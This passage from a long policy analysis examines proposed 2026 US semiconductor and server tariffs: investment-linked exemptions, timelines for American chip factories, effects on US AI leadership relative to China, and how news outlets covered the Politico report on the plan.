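The word "targeted" didn't settle the matter either. *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* (McLoone, 2026) described the plan as a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a tariff can cover many products and still apply to few companies.

Lutnick pointed to pharmaceuticals as the model. The administration gave tariff relief to drug companies that built factories in the United States and accepted "most-favored-nation" pricing, which ties American drug prices to the lower ones paid abroad. Lutnick did not say whether chipmakers would also face a condition beyond building factories.

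### How investment-linked relief would work

The relief Lutnick favors could affect a chipmaker's decisions. Under Washington's trade deal with Taiwan, for example, a chipmaker building a US factory can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity duty-free during construction and pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit. After construction, the duty-free allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity.

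Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker sells American customers chips from 400,000 wafers a year, worth $40,000 per wafer, and plans a US factory that can process 100,000 wafers a year. The table shows what the chipmaker would owe under a 25% tariff, ignoring the reduced rate.

| Stage | Wafers imported | Duty-free | Taxed | Yearly duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No US factory | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | $4 billion |
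| Factory under construction | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Factory finished | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | $1.5 billion |

The plan saves the company $2.5 billion a year before the factory has produced anything. This partly addresses the industry's complaint about timing, because the allowance is largest while American production is still unavailable.

Finishing the factory does not lower the duty further, because the allowance shrinks by 100,000 wafers, the same amount as the company's imports. A chipmaker could therefore build slowly and keep most of the benefit, unless the government set and enforced a firm end to the approved construction period.

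The formula also gives a company a strong reason to build more US capacity, up to a point. Each additional wafer of planned US capacity exempts 2.5 imported wafers from a duty of $10,000 each, which saves the company $25,000 a year. Once the company plans enough US capacity for 40% of its American sales (160,000 wafers in this example), it owes nothing, and the tariff gives it no reason to add more.

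A simpler rule that exempted every company with a US factory or a pledge to build one would create much less pressure. CSIS noted that Nvidia, TSMC, Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all committed to manufacturing in the United States. The rule would therefore add very little to the cost of data centers, but it would mostly reward decisions that companies had already made.

Even Lutnick's more demanding structure could exempt many chips. NDTV Profit, citing Politico, reported that TSMC expects to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona once it has built all the planned factories. Under the Taiwan formula, those factories would let TSMC import another 45% duty-free, so three-quarters of its most advanced output could reach American buyers without a tariff.

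The allowance would be much smaller if the government counted only factories already under construction. That may explain why an industry representative told Politico that the volumes under discussion would not meet even the hyperscalers' needs.

The formula also leaves two gaps that matter for data centers, one of which is server assembly. Taiwan's agreement with Washington envisages more investment in US electronics manufacturing, including for AI, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. But a company that opened a server plant in Texas would earn nothing, because the formula counts only chip production.

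Memory is the other gap. 황 (2026), in *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*, reported that South Korea's SK hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana on 27 August, the day Politico's article appeared. The company is investing more than $4 billion in the plant, which will package high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors use. Packaging connects and encloses finished chips, so the plant would not necessarily count as chip production. 황 notes that the effect on Korean companies will depend on which investments Washington recognises.

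### The case for fewer exemptions

Some supporters of the tariff worry that the administration will exempt companies too easily. In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, welcomed the prospect of chip tariffs because of China's threats against Taiwan. But Lutnick had suggested that companies could avoid the duty if they "commit" to building in the United States during Trump's term. The foundation warned that this could excuse companies that did the bare minimum or broke their promises, leaving the tariffs "toothless".

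Kenneth Rapoza, an analyst at the pro-tariff Coalition for a Prosperous America, made a more detailed case that year in *Trump’s Chip Tariffs Must Be Strong, Comprehensive, And Loophole-Free*. He argued that subsidies can pay for American factories but can't make anyone buy their chips. Without a tariff, he argued, companies such as Apple and Dell would keep ordering chips from Taiwan and South Korea, and factories that taxpayers had helped build could stand idle. His example was Samsung, which had delayed a $44 billion factory in Texas for lack of customers.

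Rapoza also wanted the tariff to cover the chips inside finished goods, since the United States imported $140 billion of computers in 2024 but only $40 billion of loose chips. He wanted any exemptions limited to companies that were actively investing in US factories and keeping their projects on schedule. The government would take the benefits back from companies that broke their promises, and the exemptions would end when the factories opened.

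These conditions would fix the weakness in the Taiwan formula, because a company that delayed its factory would lose its relief. They would also make the tariff more expensive for data centers, especially if a supplier fell behind schedule for reasons its customers couldn't control. Rapoza urged caution with American medical device makers but did not discuss data centers.

His concern about customers looks out of date for advanced chips, because buyers are already waiting for TSMC's wafers and its factories don't need a tariff to find them. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked him for more from the same stage, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. TSMC has also sent teams to Texas to look for another site, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s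 A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

Rapoza's argument is stronger for older kinds of chips. Wei said in July that demand for many of them was "not that strong". The argument could also apply to advanced chips if the AI boom faded. TSMC has no firm schedule for its latest $100 billion investment in Arizona and says the pace depends on demand. In a downturn, the company might slow its American expansion first because its overseas factories earn lower margins than those in Taiwan, but a tariff would give it a reason not to.

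### Can American factories supply the chips in time?

The industry's main reply is that a tariff can't move production to factories that don't exist yet. TSMC, for example, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, more than three years later. CSIS found that US chip factories take over three years on average from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan.

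TSMC moved the planned start of production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. It has since finished the building and is installing machines, and volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC expects the third factory to reach volume production by the end of the decade, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*.

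The fourth factory broke ground in March 2026 and the fifth on 4 December. If the fifth takes as long as the first, it will open around mid-2030. A factory built in response to a new tariff in 2027 would probably open even later. Data-center developers could therefore pay the duty for most of CCIA's 2026–2030 period before the tariff led to any additional American chips.

Wei also said that developing a new chip technology, building capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. That figure includes research, so it doesn't measure how long a factory alone takes. It is more relevant to buyers considering a switch from TSMC to Intel or Samsung, which Wei said takes about five years because the customer has to learn the new supplier's technology and test chips on it.

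#### What Arizona makes now

Arizona already produces chips in large numbers. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million from the site in 2026, and AMD has shipped "millions" of its Arizona-made EPYC data-center processors. Tradingcenter.it points out that the two figures can't be added to estimate total output, because Apple's is a one-year production forecast and AMD's counts processors already shipped. Chips also vary in size, so neither number shows how many wafers the factory processes.

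EPYC chips are general-purpose server processors. They go into data centers, but they don't replace the GPUs that account for most of the cost of an AI server.

Advanced chips made in Arizona also have to leave the country before they can go into an AI server. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so the wafers go to Taiwan, where workers connect the chips to each other and to memory. The finished product then returns to the United States as an import. Unless the tariff gave credit for the American wafer, a company that followed Lutnick's advice and built in the United States could still owe duty on its own chips.

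TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, the site can't supply a fully American AI chip. Packaging is also scarce worldwide. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

#### The higher cost of American chips

CSIS found that a standard factory for older logic chips costs 10% more to build and 35% more to run in the United States than in Taiwan, even after existing US subsidies. It also cited Morris Chang's estimate that producing a chip in Arizona costs 50% more. CSIS calls Chang TSMC's CEO, but he is the company's retired founder, so his estimate is not current company guidance.

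TSMC's forecasts suggest it can bear the extra cost. It expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Observer reported that its margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

A 25% tariff could more than cover the extra cost of making chips in Arizona. TSMC's margin is about 66%, so a chip it sells for $100 costs roughly $34 to make. If making it in Arizona cost 50% more, the difference would be $17, while the duty on the imported chip would be $25. The duty on a finished Nvidia processor would be larger because it would apply to Nvidia's price, which includes Nvidia's profit.

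Tariff supporters therefore have a good answer to the claim that American chips are too expensive to compete. But the calculation also suggests that a 17% tariff would be enough to close even Chang's cost gap. Tariffs at any rate also can't get chips from factories that aren't ready to open.

Besides money, a new factory needs workers and permits, and a tariff does not directly help it get either. CSIS expects the US chip industry to need nearly 115,000 more workers by 2030 and warns that about 67,000 of those jobs could go unfilled. Permitting adds one to two years compared with Asia.

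#### Assembling servers in the United States

Companies could move server assembly faster than chip production. A leading-edge chip factory costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, while much of the work on an AI server is rack assembly and testing. CSIS still expected server assembly to take several years to move to the United States, which imports nearly all of its servers.

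A tariff on both chips and servers would give companies only a modest reason to move server assembly to the United States. Moving assembly of a $300,000 AI server from Mexico to Texas would cut the duty from $75,000 to $65,250, because the importer would owe it only on the chips. The saving is about 3% of the server's value, and it would be smaller if the Texas plant also had to pay the duty on imported circuit boards.

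Exempting loose chips while taxing finished servers would create a much stronger incentive for domestic assembly, because assembling servers in Texas would avoid the whole $75,000. But it would give chipmakers no reason to build factories in the United States, so the administration would have to choose whether it wanted server assembly or chip manufacturing more.

#### Supply by 2032

Mint quotes Lutnick as saying that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States and that the share is heading for 40% and then 50%. The article gives no date for either target.

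CSIS projects that US chip manufacturing capacity will roughly triple by 2032, enough to supply nearly 30% of the world's advanced logic chips. If Americans were buying 60% of the world's supply by then, US factories could cover about half their demand, so Lutnick's 50% is possible. CSIS published its forecast in May, before TSMC added $100 billion to its plans.

The 2032 date is harder to defend. TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips and expects to have about 30% of that capacity in Arizona only after it finishes all its planned factories there. For the United States to reach 30% of world supply by 2032, TSMC would have to complete most of that program, which has no firm schedule, or rivals would have to fill the gap. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab chip project aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, but Musk acknowledged considerable uncertainty about that date.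 TSMC is also building 13 factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, more than twice as many as it has in development overseas.

The industry is therefore right that American factories can't supply most of the chips for data centers planned through 2030. But this is an argument about when to charge the duty, and supporters can reply that the factories of the early 2030s depend on decisions companies make now. A tariff announced today and phased in as American capacity grew could influence those decisions while taxing the first years of the buildout less.

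CSIS's proposed five-year exemption for data centers would work similarly. The government would set targets for monthly US wafer production and phase in tariffs as manufacturers met them. Companies using the exemption would report each year where they bought their chips and what they had invested. The phase-in period that officials were considering in August could serve the same purpose if it were long enough.

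A delayed tariff would influence investment only if companies expected it to last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, probably before a factory started in response to the tariff would open, and a later president could lower the tariff by proclamation.

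## Would the tariff weaken US leadership in AI?

A server tariff could stop a fair number of American data centers from being built and still leave the United States far ahead of China in AI. How much the tariff would weaken US leadership depends on what people mean by leadership, which the critics in Politico's article did not define.

### Four meanings of leadership

AI leadership can refer to the computing capacity on US soil, the capacity US companies own anywhere, the quality of a country's best AI models, or how widely people and businesses use AI. Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, combined two of these at a House hearing in April 2026, when he said whoever "fields the best models running on the best infrastructure" would probably win the AI race, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The AI company Anthropic wants democracies to lead in both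 developing and deploying AI.

A server tariff most directly affects data-center capacity in the United States, because companies pay it only on equipment they bring into the country. If Microsoft moved a planned data center from Ohio to Canada, the United States would lose the site, but Microsoft would still own the chips and American customers could still use them.

Ownership is less certain in the Gulf, where a state fund might pay for a project and keep the chips. Gulf governments are trying to attract developers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, calls the US lead "fragile". But in April the research group Epoch AI warned in *Geopolitics of AI* that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

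Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba use overseas data centers equipped with Nvidia chips. A data center's location is therefore weak evidence of whose models are trained there.

### The administration's stated goals

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. White House officials argue on the plan's website that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that Trump's epigraph to the plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

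Trump promised "the largest, most powerful, and advanced AI infrastructure anywhere on the planet", according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*. An executive order he signed at the same time made the "rapid and efficient buildout" of data centers a priority and offered federal land for them. The order's text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load. The January tariff exemption has the same threshold, so ending it would raise costs for the projects that Trump told agencies to speed up.

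But the administration also wants more manufacturing. Trump began the same order by celebrating "a golden age for American manufacturing and technological dominance", according to the text at CounselStack, a legal database. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the Action Plan also aims to restore US chip production. A server tariff would support that production but weaken US leadership in AI, at least until American factories could supply the chips.

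*Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, found a "significant tension" between Trump's AI ambitions and broad chip tariffs. It added that high tariffs on the equipment for chip factories and data centers would make foreign investment pledges less credible, because the projects would no longer make economic sense.

So the critics are right that a server tariff conflicts with the goal of a rapid buildout. The tariff is much less likely to break Trump's promise to have the world's largest AI infrastructure, because another country would have to build more than the US.

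### How far ahead is the United States?

China is the only plausible rival, and it is far behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share has risen from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relayed Epoch's figures.

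The gap in ownership is larger. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total by Epoch's median estimate. Including them would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%.

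Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, gives a sense of the difference. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings from satellite images, worked out how much power it could support, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

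That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. At the top of the range, Horinger would have about 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then, the largest American sites will probably have grown much more.

China's reported data-center plan adds little to the case that the tariff would weaken US leadership in AI. The government is drafting a program to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network in which at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. That is about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that US hyperscalers were due to spend in 2026. Officials had already given the $295 billion figure in January 2025, as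 Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out, although The Next Web cited the plan as a sign that China was not waiting for Washington to finish its tariff review.

The duty on American servers, about $70 billion a year at 2026 import levels, would exceed China's yearly spending under the plan. That makes the tariff look expensive, but the plan is also small and does not cover everything China spends. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to invest about $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the five American hyperscalers.

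China's main problem is a shortage of good chips, which more money would not solve. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### How large would a slowdown have to be?

CCIA estimates that a tariff would reduce planned US construction by about 20%. The table applies that cut to three measures of the US lead and assumes that China's total stays the same.

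| Measure | US lead now | After a 20% US cut | US cut needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 7.2 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 86% |
| AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | 14 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 93% |
| Investment by the largest companies, 2026 | 7.5 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 | 87% |

The test overstates the tariff's effect, because CCIA's 20% applies only to future construction and existing data centers would keep running. Even if China received the chips that American builders gave up, the two countries would tie on the first measure only if the US cut reached 43%. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so most of the lost orders would go to other countries.

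Export controls on AI chips matter far more to the US lead over China than a server tariff does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Trump has already said that Nvidia may sell the H200 there.

### From computing power to better models

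The US lead in AI models is much narrower than its lead in chips. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, Heffernan reported.

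These figures give a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shorten the US lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months of the 13-month lead. Losing 20% of US computing power would undo about a third of a doubling, or about one month. If distillation halves the effect, the actual lead would shrink by about two weeks.

The growth of the largest data centers gives another estimate of the delay. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if each new record site were 20% smaller than planned, the United States would reach any given capacity a little over two months late.

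Whether a delay of a few weeks or two months matters is partly a political question. 80,000 Hours reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, almost any policy that slows American companies can look like a threat to US leadership.

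The leading AI companies could also keep training bigger models for a while even if total computing capacity grew more slowly. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power goes to other users, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing fast enough to take a larger share. Within a few years, they may use so much of the total that they can no longer make up for slower growth this way.

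Other American policies already have a larger effect on the gap. In November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that overseas data centers can provide to Chinese companies. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all such access could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that limits on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

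Leadership in the wide use of AI is the hardest kind to measure. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that a focus on computing power makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides areas where China could do well, such as devices and the networks that connect them. Chinese models often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, because they are cheap and anyone can download them, Heffernan wrote. A tariff that made American computing more expensive would give foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese models. The effect would be smaller inside the United States, since a company that ran a Chinese model on newly imported servers would face the same duty.

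### ITIF's ten-year estimate

In June 2026, ITIF estimated that a 25% chip tariff kept in place for ten years would cost the United States a cumulative $1.6 trillion in GDP. The loss would come from businesses buying less technology as it gets more expensive. For example, a manufacturer might put off buying robots or an automated inventory system, and its workers would then produce less than they could have.

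ITIF calculated that the loss would start at about $58 billion, or $170 per person, in the first year. By the tenth year, the cumulative loss would reach $4,825 per person. A 10% tariff would cost $497 billion over the decade, and a 50% tariff would cost $4.4 trillion.

The result depends heavily on how much technology American businesses already own. ITIF's figure of $396 billion is 22% of the equipment that US manufacturers owned in 2022, so it leaves out nearly all data-center equipment. Hyperscalers were due to invest almost twice that amount in 2026 alone. If the true stock were ten times larger, the same $12.5 billion drop in purchases would reduce growth by about 0.02% in the first year instead of 0.19%. Counting imported servers would raise the estimate again.

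A more serious problem with ITIF's forecast for the stock itself is that most of the first-year decline comes from the model's assumptions about replacement. ITIF expects the stock to fall 13.8% in the first year of the tariff and to reach $246 billion by the seventh. The first-year figure assumes that 22.8% of the equipment wears out and that only the $35.6 billion of chip imports remaining under the tariff replaces it. Without a tariff, imports would be $48.1 billion and the stock would still fall by 10.7%. The replacement assumptions probably also inflate the later losses, because the same drop in purchases is a larger share of a smaller stock.

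The $1.6 trillion figure is therefore a weak estimate of the tariff's cost, although the mechanism is sensible. It also measures growth rather than leadership, and a country can grow more slowly and keep its lead. On leadership, ITIF argues that higher costs would slow model training at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while China subsidizes its own developers. Bucci similarly warned that broad chip tariffs could give China an advantage. Neither estimated how much China would narrow the US lead.

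### Who would be hurt most?

The largest companies would pay most of the tariff, but smaller buyers would have more trouble coping with it. A university with $3 million could buy ten AI servers at $300,000 each, but only eight with a 25% tariff. Microsoft can borrow to make up the difference, while a university usually has to wait for another grant. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that universities and governments were already losing ground to companies.

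Most AI developers, including many leading ones, do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent them, so they would pay the tariff through higher cloud prices. Startups would also have to compete for scarce capacity with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue is growing rapidly.

The hyperscalers could even gain something from the tariff. They already own most of the world's AI computing power and would owe no duty on servers they had imported earlier. If the tariff raised the cost of new servers and rental prices rose with it, they could earn more from the old ones. A new cloud company would have to buy all its equipment at the higher price.

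The choice of exemptions could widen this gap. If the administration kept the data-center exemption, with its 100-megawatt minimum, but dropped those for research and startups, Microsoft could equip a large campus duty-free while a private university paid the full 25% for a small cluster. Tariff relief tied to investment would also favor companies that can finance or build chip plants. ITIF wants this relief to cover companies that invest in AI infrastructure. That would help cloud providers but do little for a laboratory that buys ten servers.

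### Is dependence on Taiwan the greater danger?

Supporters of a tariff can accept all of this and still argue that dependence on Taiwan is the bigger threat to American leadership. A 20% slowdown would leave the United States well ahead, while a blockade of Taiwan could stop nearly all new AI capacity at once. Bessent said in January that a blockade would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* likewise concludes that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers.

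China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the US economy. But Huawei could keep making some AI chips in China, while no other manufacturer could replace TSMC at the scale Nvidia needs.

The argument for a tariff depends on how likely a blockade of Taiwan is and how long it would last. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a blockade that stops all new US AI capacity for one year. The expected loss is 5% of a year's construction, much less than the 20% that CCIA expects from the tariff. A three-year blockade would raise the expected loss to 15%. The 5% chance is hypothetical, and US intelligence agencies do not think that China currently plans to invade Taiwan in 2027. If the tariff slowed construction by only a few percent, which is possible given how hyperscalers responded to expensive memory, it could be worthwhile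 if it really reduced the danger.

However, the tariff would have to bring about that reduction, and it could do little before the early 2030s. Other analysts who worry about Taiwan prefer different remedies. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to use dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, including to Beijing. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) rejects self-sufficiency in chips as unrealistic and recommends more varied suppliers, approved backup sources and targeted investment in capacity.

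A server tariff could also leave the United States less prepared for a blockade in the next few years. Once new chips stopped arriving, American companies would have to rely on the servers they already had, and the tariff would have given them a reason to import fewer.

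## How did the press present the conflict between tariffs and data centers?

Most news articles about the August plan described a conflict between two of Trump's aims, bringing chip production to the United States and building AI data centers quickly. The conflict is real if data centers lose the exemption they have had since January. But many outlets didn't mention that exemption, and nearly all of them took their facts from one Politico article.

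### What each outlet put first

Gizmodo presented the conflict most bluntly, with a headline about Trump's "Love of Tariffs" and his "Love of Data Centers". To explain both, it reported that the administration had removed obstacles for AI companies but had also struck investment deals with TSMC and taken stakes in chipmakers such as Intel. But Gizmodo was wrong to call AI an "unlikely new target" for tariffs. The January tariff already covered AI chips such as Nvidia's H200, and Trump had exempted data centers from it. Gizmodo mentioned neither fact, so its readers could not tell that data centers were at risk largely because they could lose an exemption.

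The Free Press Journal and Mint both led with the industry's forecast of an "AI setback". Mint's headline attributed the warning to the tech industry, and its article called the conflict "potential", while The Free Press Journal stated the conflict as a fact.

Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that the January exemptions "may be scrapped", which was more useful to anyone planning a data center. Hsiao took the same angle in Digitimes, and the headline there valued the "server imports" behind the exemption at $143 billion. That total probably includes some desktop computers.

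TechSpot's *New US tariffs threaten to make PCs, game consoles, and data centers* led with consumers and linked the plan to price rises already caused by the memory shortage. It also noted that the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's sweeping 2025 tariffs, leaving importers with an estimated $166 billion in refunds. It did not explain that those tariffs relied on emergency powers. The chip tariff relies on Section 232, so the ruling does not decide whether the chip tariff is legal.

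The property news service CoStar News presented the tariff as an added obstacle for data centers. Its article *Chip tariffs under review could further slow data center development* (2026) cited analysts who said that projects already faced rising costs and nationwide opposition. This account fits the evidence on construction better than one in which the tariff is the only threat.

### How much came from Politico

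Reuters, CNBC, Gizmodo, Mint, The Free Press Journal, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot all got the content of the plan from Politico, whose sources were eight unnamed people. Their articles therefore do not corroborate one another.

Reuters said in its first version of the story that it could not immediately verify the report. That version, which The Standard in Hong Kong published, has six short paragraphs and no industry warning. Reuters later added its own reporting, a reply from an unnamed White House official who dismissed reports of unannounced tariffs as speculation. Outlets that had copied the first version missed that reply.

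The first article on the plan from Mint's website, LiveMint, was *Is Donald Trump administration considering a new round of tariffs on semiconductors?* It said that the site could not confirm the report and that the White House had not yet responded to requests for comment. A few paragraphs later, it quoted the White House's reply to Politico without explaining the discrepancy.

Rewriting also made the criticism look broader than it was. Anyone who read the "dumbest" remark in Gizmodo and the "kneecapping" remark in Mint would have thought they came from two critics. CNBC attributed both remarks to one person, according to the long extract in Slashdot's *US Considers Fresh Round of Tariffs On Semiconductors* (2026), and TecnoAndroid did the same, so the two critics are very probably the same person.

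Gizmodo reported that "experts" and industry insiders expected new chip production to take years or even decades. LiveMint attributed the same estimate to industry representatives, who have an interest in making the wait sound long.

A few outlets did more than summarize. Hsiao used trade data, and CoStar News consulted analysts. On 27 August, The Next Web published an analysis of the January tariff that never mentions Politico. CNBC obtained the first confirmation from a named official when it interviewed Lutnick on 2 September. Global Times interviewed its own analyst and cited a Bloomberg article in which critics brought up the cost of data centers, so at least one other newsroom had gathered objections by then.

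TechSpot drew on Politico's reporting but noted that construction delays and fears of an AI bubble cast doubt on many planned data centers, even as lobbyists promised surging demand. Doubts about individual projects are reasonable, but there is less reason to doubt demand, since Amazon expected to be short of capacity through 2027.

### How outlets used CCIA's numbers

Politico's sources gave no tariff rate, so reporters who wanted a dollar figure had to find one elsewhere. CCIA had published a dollar figure in June, but only for a 25% tariff that covered servers and had no data-center exemption.

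Oladimeji (2026) left out those conditions in *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*, an article for the data-center trade site Baxtel. He reported CCIA's estimate that "the tariffs" could cost about $90 billion a year and delay or cancel 20% of projects. He correctly called these figures estimates, and his "could" is more cautious than the "would" in CCIA's own title. But he did not say that CCIA represents Amazon, Google and Meta, or that it had assumed a 25% rate. A reader would think CCIA had studied the August plan, even though that plan had no rate and Politico described it two months after the study appeared. He also left out relocation, so the whole 20% seems to be delayed or canceled projects.

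The Next Web handled the study much better. It told readers that CCIA's members include the companies that would pay the tariff, showed the multiplication behind the 15.6% effective tax, and fairly described the study as an advocacy document. However, directly under its headline it credited the $90 billion, the 243,000 jobs and the $450 billion to "one study", and it didn't mention CCIA's interest until much later in the article. It also did not address the weakest step, CCIA's assumed loss rates for each group of builders.

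The Next Web predicted that the estimate of lost capacity would be the one people quoted. Oladimeji quoted it the next day.

The Free Press Journal and Tom's Hardware also named CCIA's members. The Free Press Journal used none of CCIA's figures, so it gave readers no sense of scale, but it also avoided attaching a precise number to a tariff whose rate nobody knew.

Neither The Next Web nor Oladimeji compared CCIA's figures with the scenarios CSIS had published in May. The comparison would have shown readers how much the cost depends on the tariff's design.

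### The White House's answer and the security case

The table compares nine early articles on three points that a reader needed in order to judge the warning.

| Outlet or author | January data-center exemption | CCIA | White House reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Mint | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Quoted |
| The Free Press Journal | Not mentioned | Members named, no figures | Paraphrased |
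| Tom's Hardware | In the headline | Members named | One line |
| TechSpot | Only earlier exceptions for electronics | Not mentioned | None |
| The Next Web | Main subject | Figures, members and method | None |
| Oladimeji | Not mentioned | Figures only | Quoted |
| Avcioglu | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Quoted |
| The Standard (Reuters) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No response yet |

Some outlets gave the White House more room than others. Oladimeji gave its spokesperson, Kush Desai, two of his five paragraphs and the industry only one. Avcioglu, writing for the Turkish outlet Anews, reported the industry's warnings and Desai's statement, and added that polls show most Americans disapprove of higher tariffs. But Desai did not explain why the administration considered dependence on foreign chips dangerous, so an outlet could quote him in full and still omit the security argument.

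LiveMint's first article reported that trade hawks worry about American companies' reliance on Taiwanese chips in case China invades the island. It quoted Michael Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a right-leaning think tank, who called making supply chains less risky "one of the central geopolitical questions of our lifetime". But he also said that making many of these chips in the United States would be "really expensive".

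Mint's later article, which had "AI setback" in its headline, left out Sobolik and the risk of invasion. It repeated that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, which is the administration's strongest argument for a tariff, but used this fact only to show that American companies would have to keep importing chips.

A very short market summary by de Sa-Mota (2026) in *Trump Trade* mentioned both sides in one sentence, noting the possible rise in AI infrastructure costs and the relief for US manufacturing. It credited Politico's reporters by name.

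### Writers who saw no contradiction

Tariff-friendly outlets seem to have published little in direct reply to Politico. Their clearest denials that tariffs conflict with data-center construction are about a year older. A Townhall column, *President Trump's Chip Policy Will Win the Global AI Future* (2025), argued that the United States can guarantee its lead in AI only by making chips at home and creating demand for them. It welcomed Trump's threat of a 100% tariff and warned against exemptions that companies could exploit.

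An opinion piece in Newsweek (2025), republished by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called for tariffs to be "applied immediately" with few exemptions. Companies that produce abroad would have to meet at least a "chip-for-chip" standard, matching their chip imports with American production. The piece also proposed "Buy American" preferences in federal purchasing, which would create demand for domestic chips without raising the price of private companies' servers.

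The argument in both pieces is reasonable for the 2030s but less convincing for the years before new factories could open. Both pieces appeared before Trump created the data-center exemption, so neither could cover the effect of removing it.

Lutnick does not appear to see a contradiction either. On 2 September he said that people protesting against new data centers had been misled by foreign influence, and he urged communities to embrace the facilities, according to Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper. Its headline paired his support for data centers with his confirmation that chip tariffs were coming.

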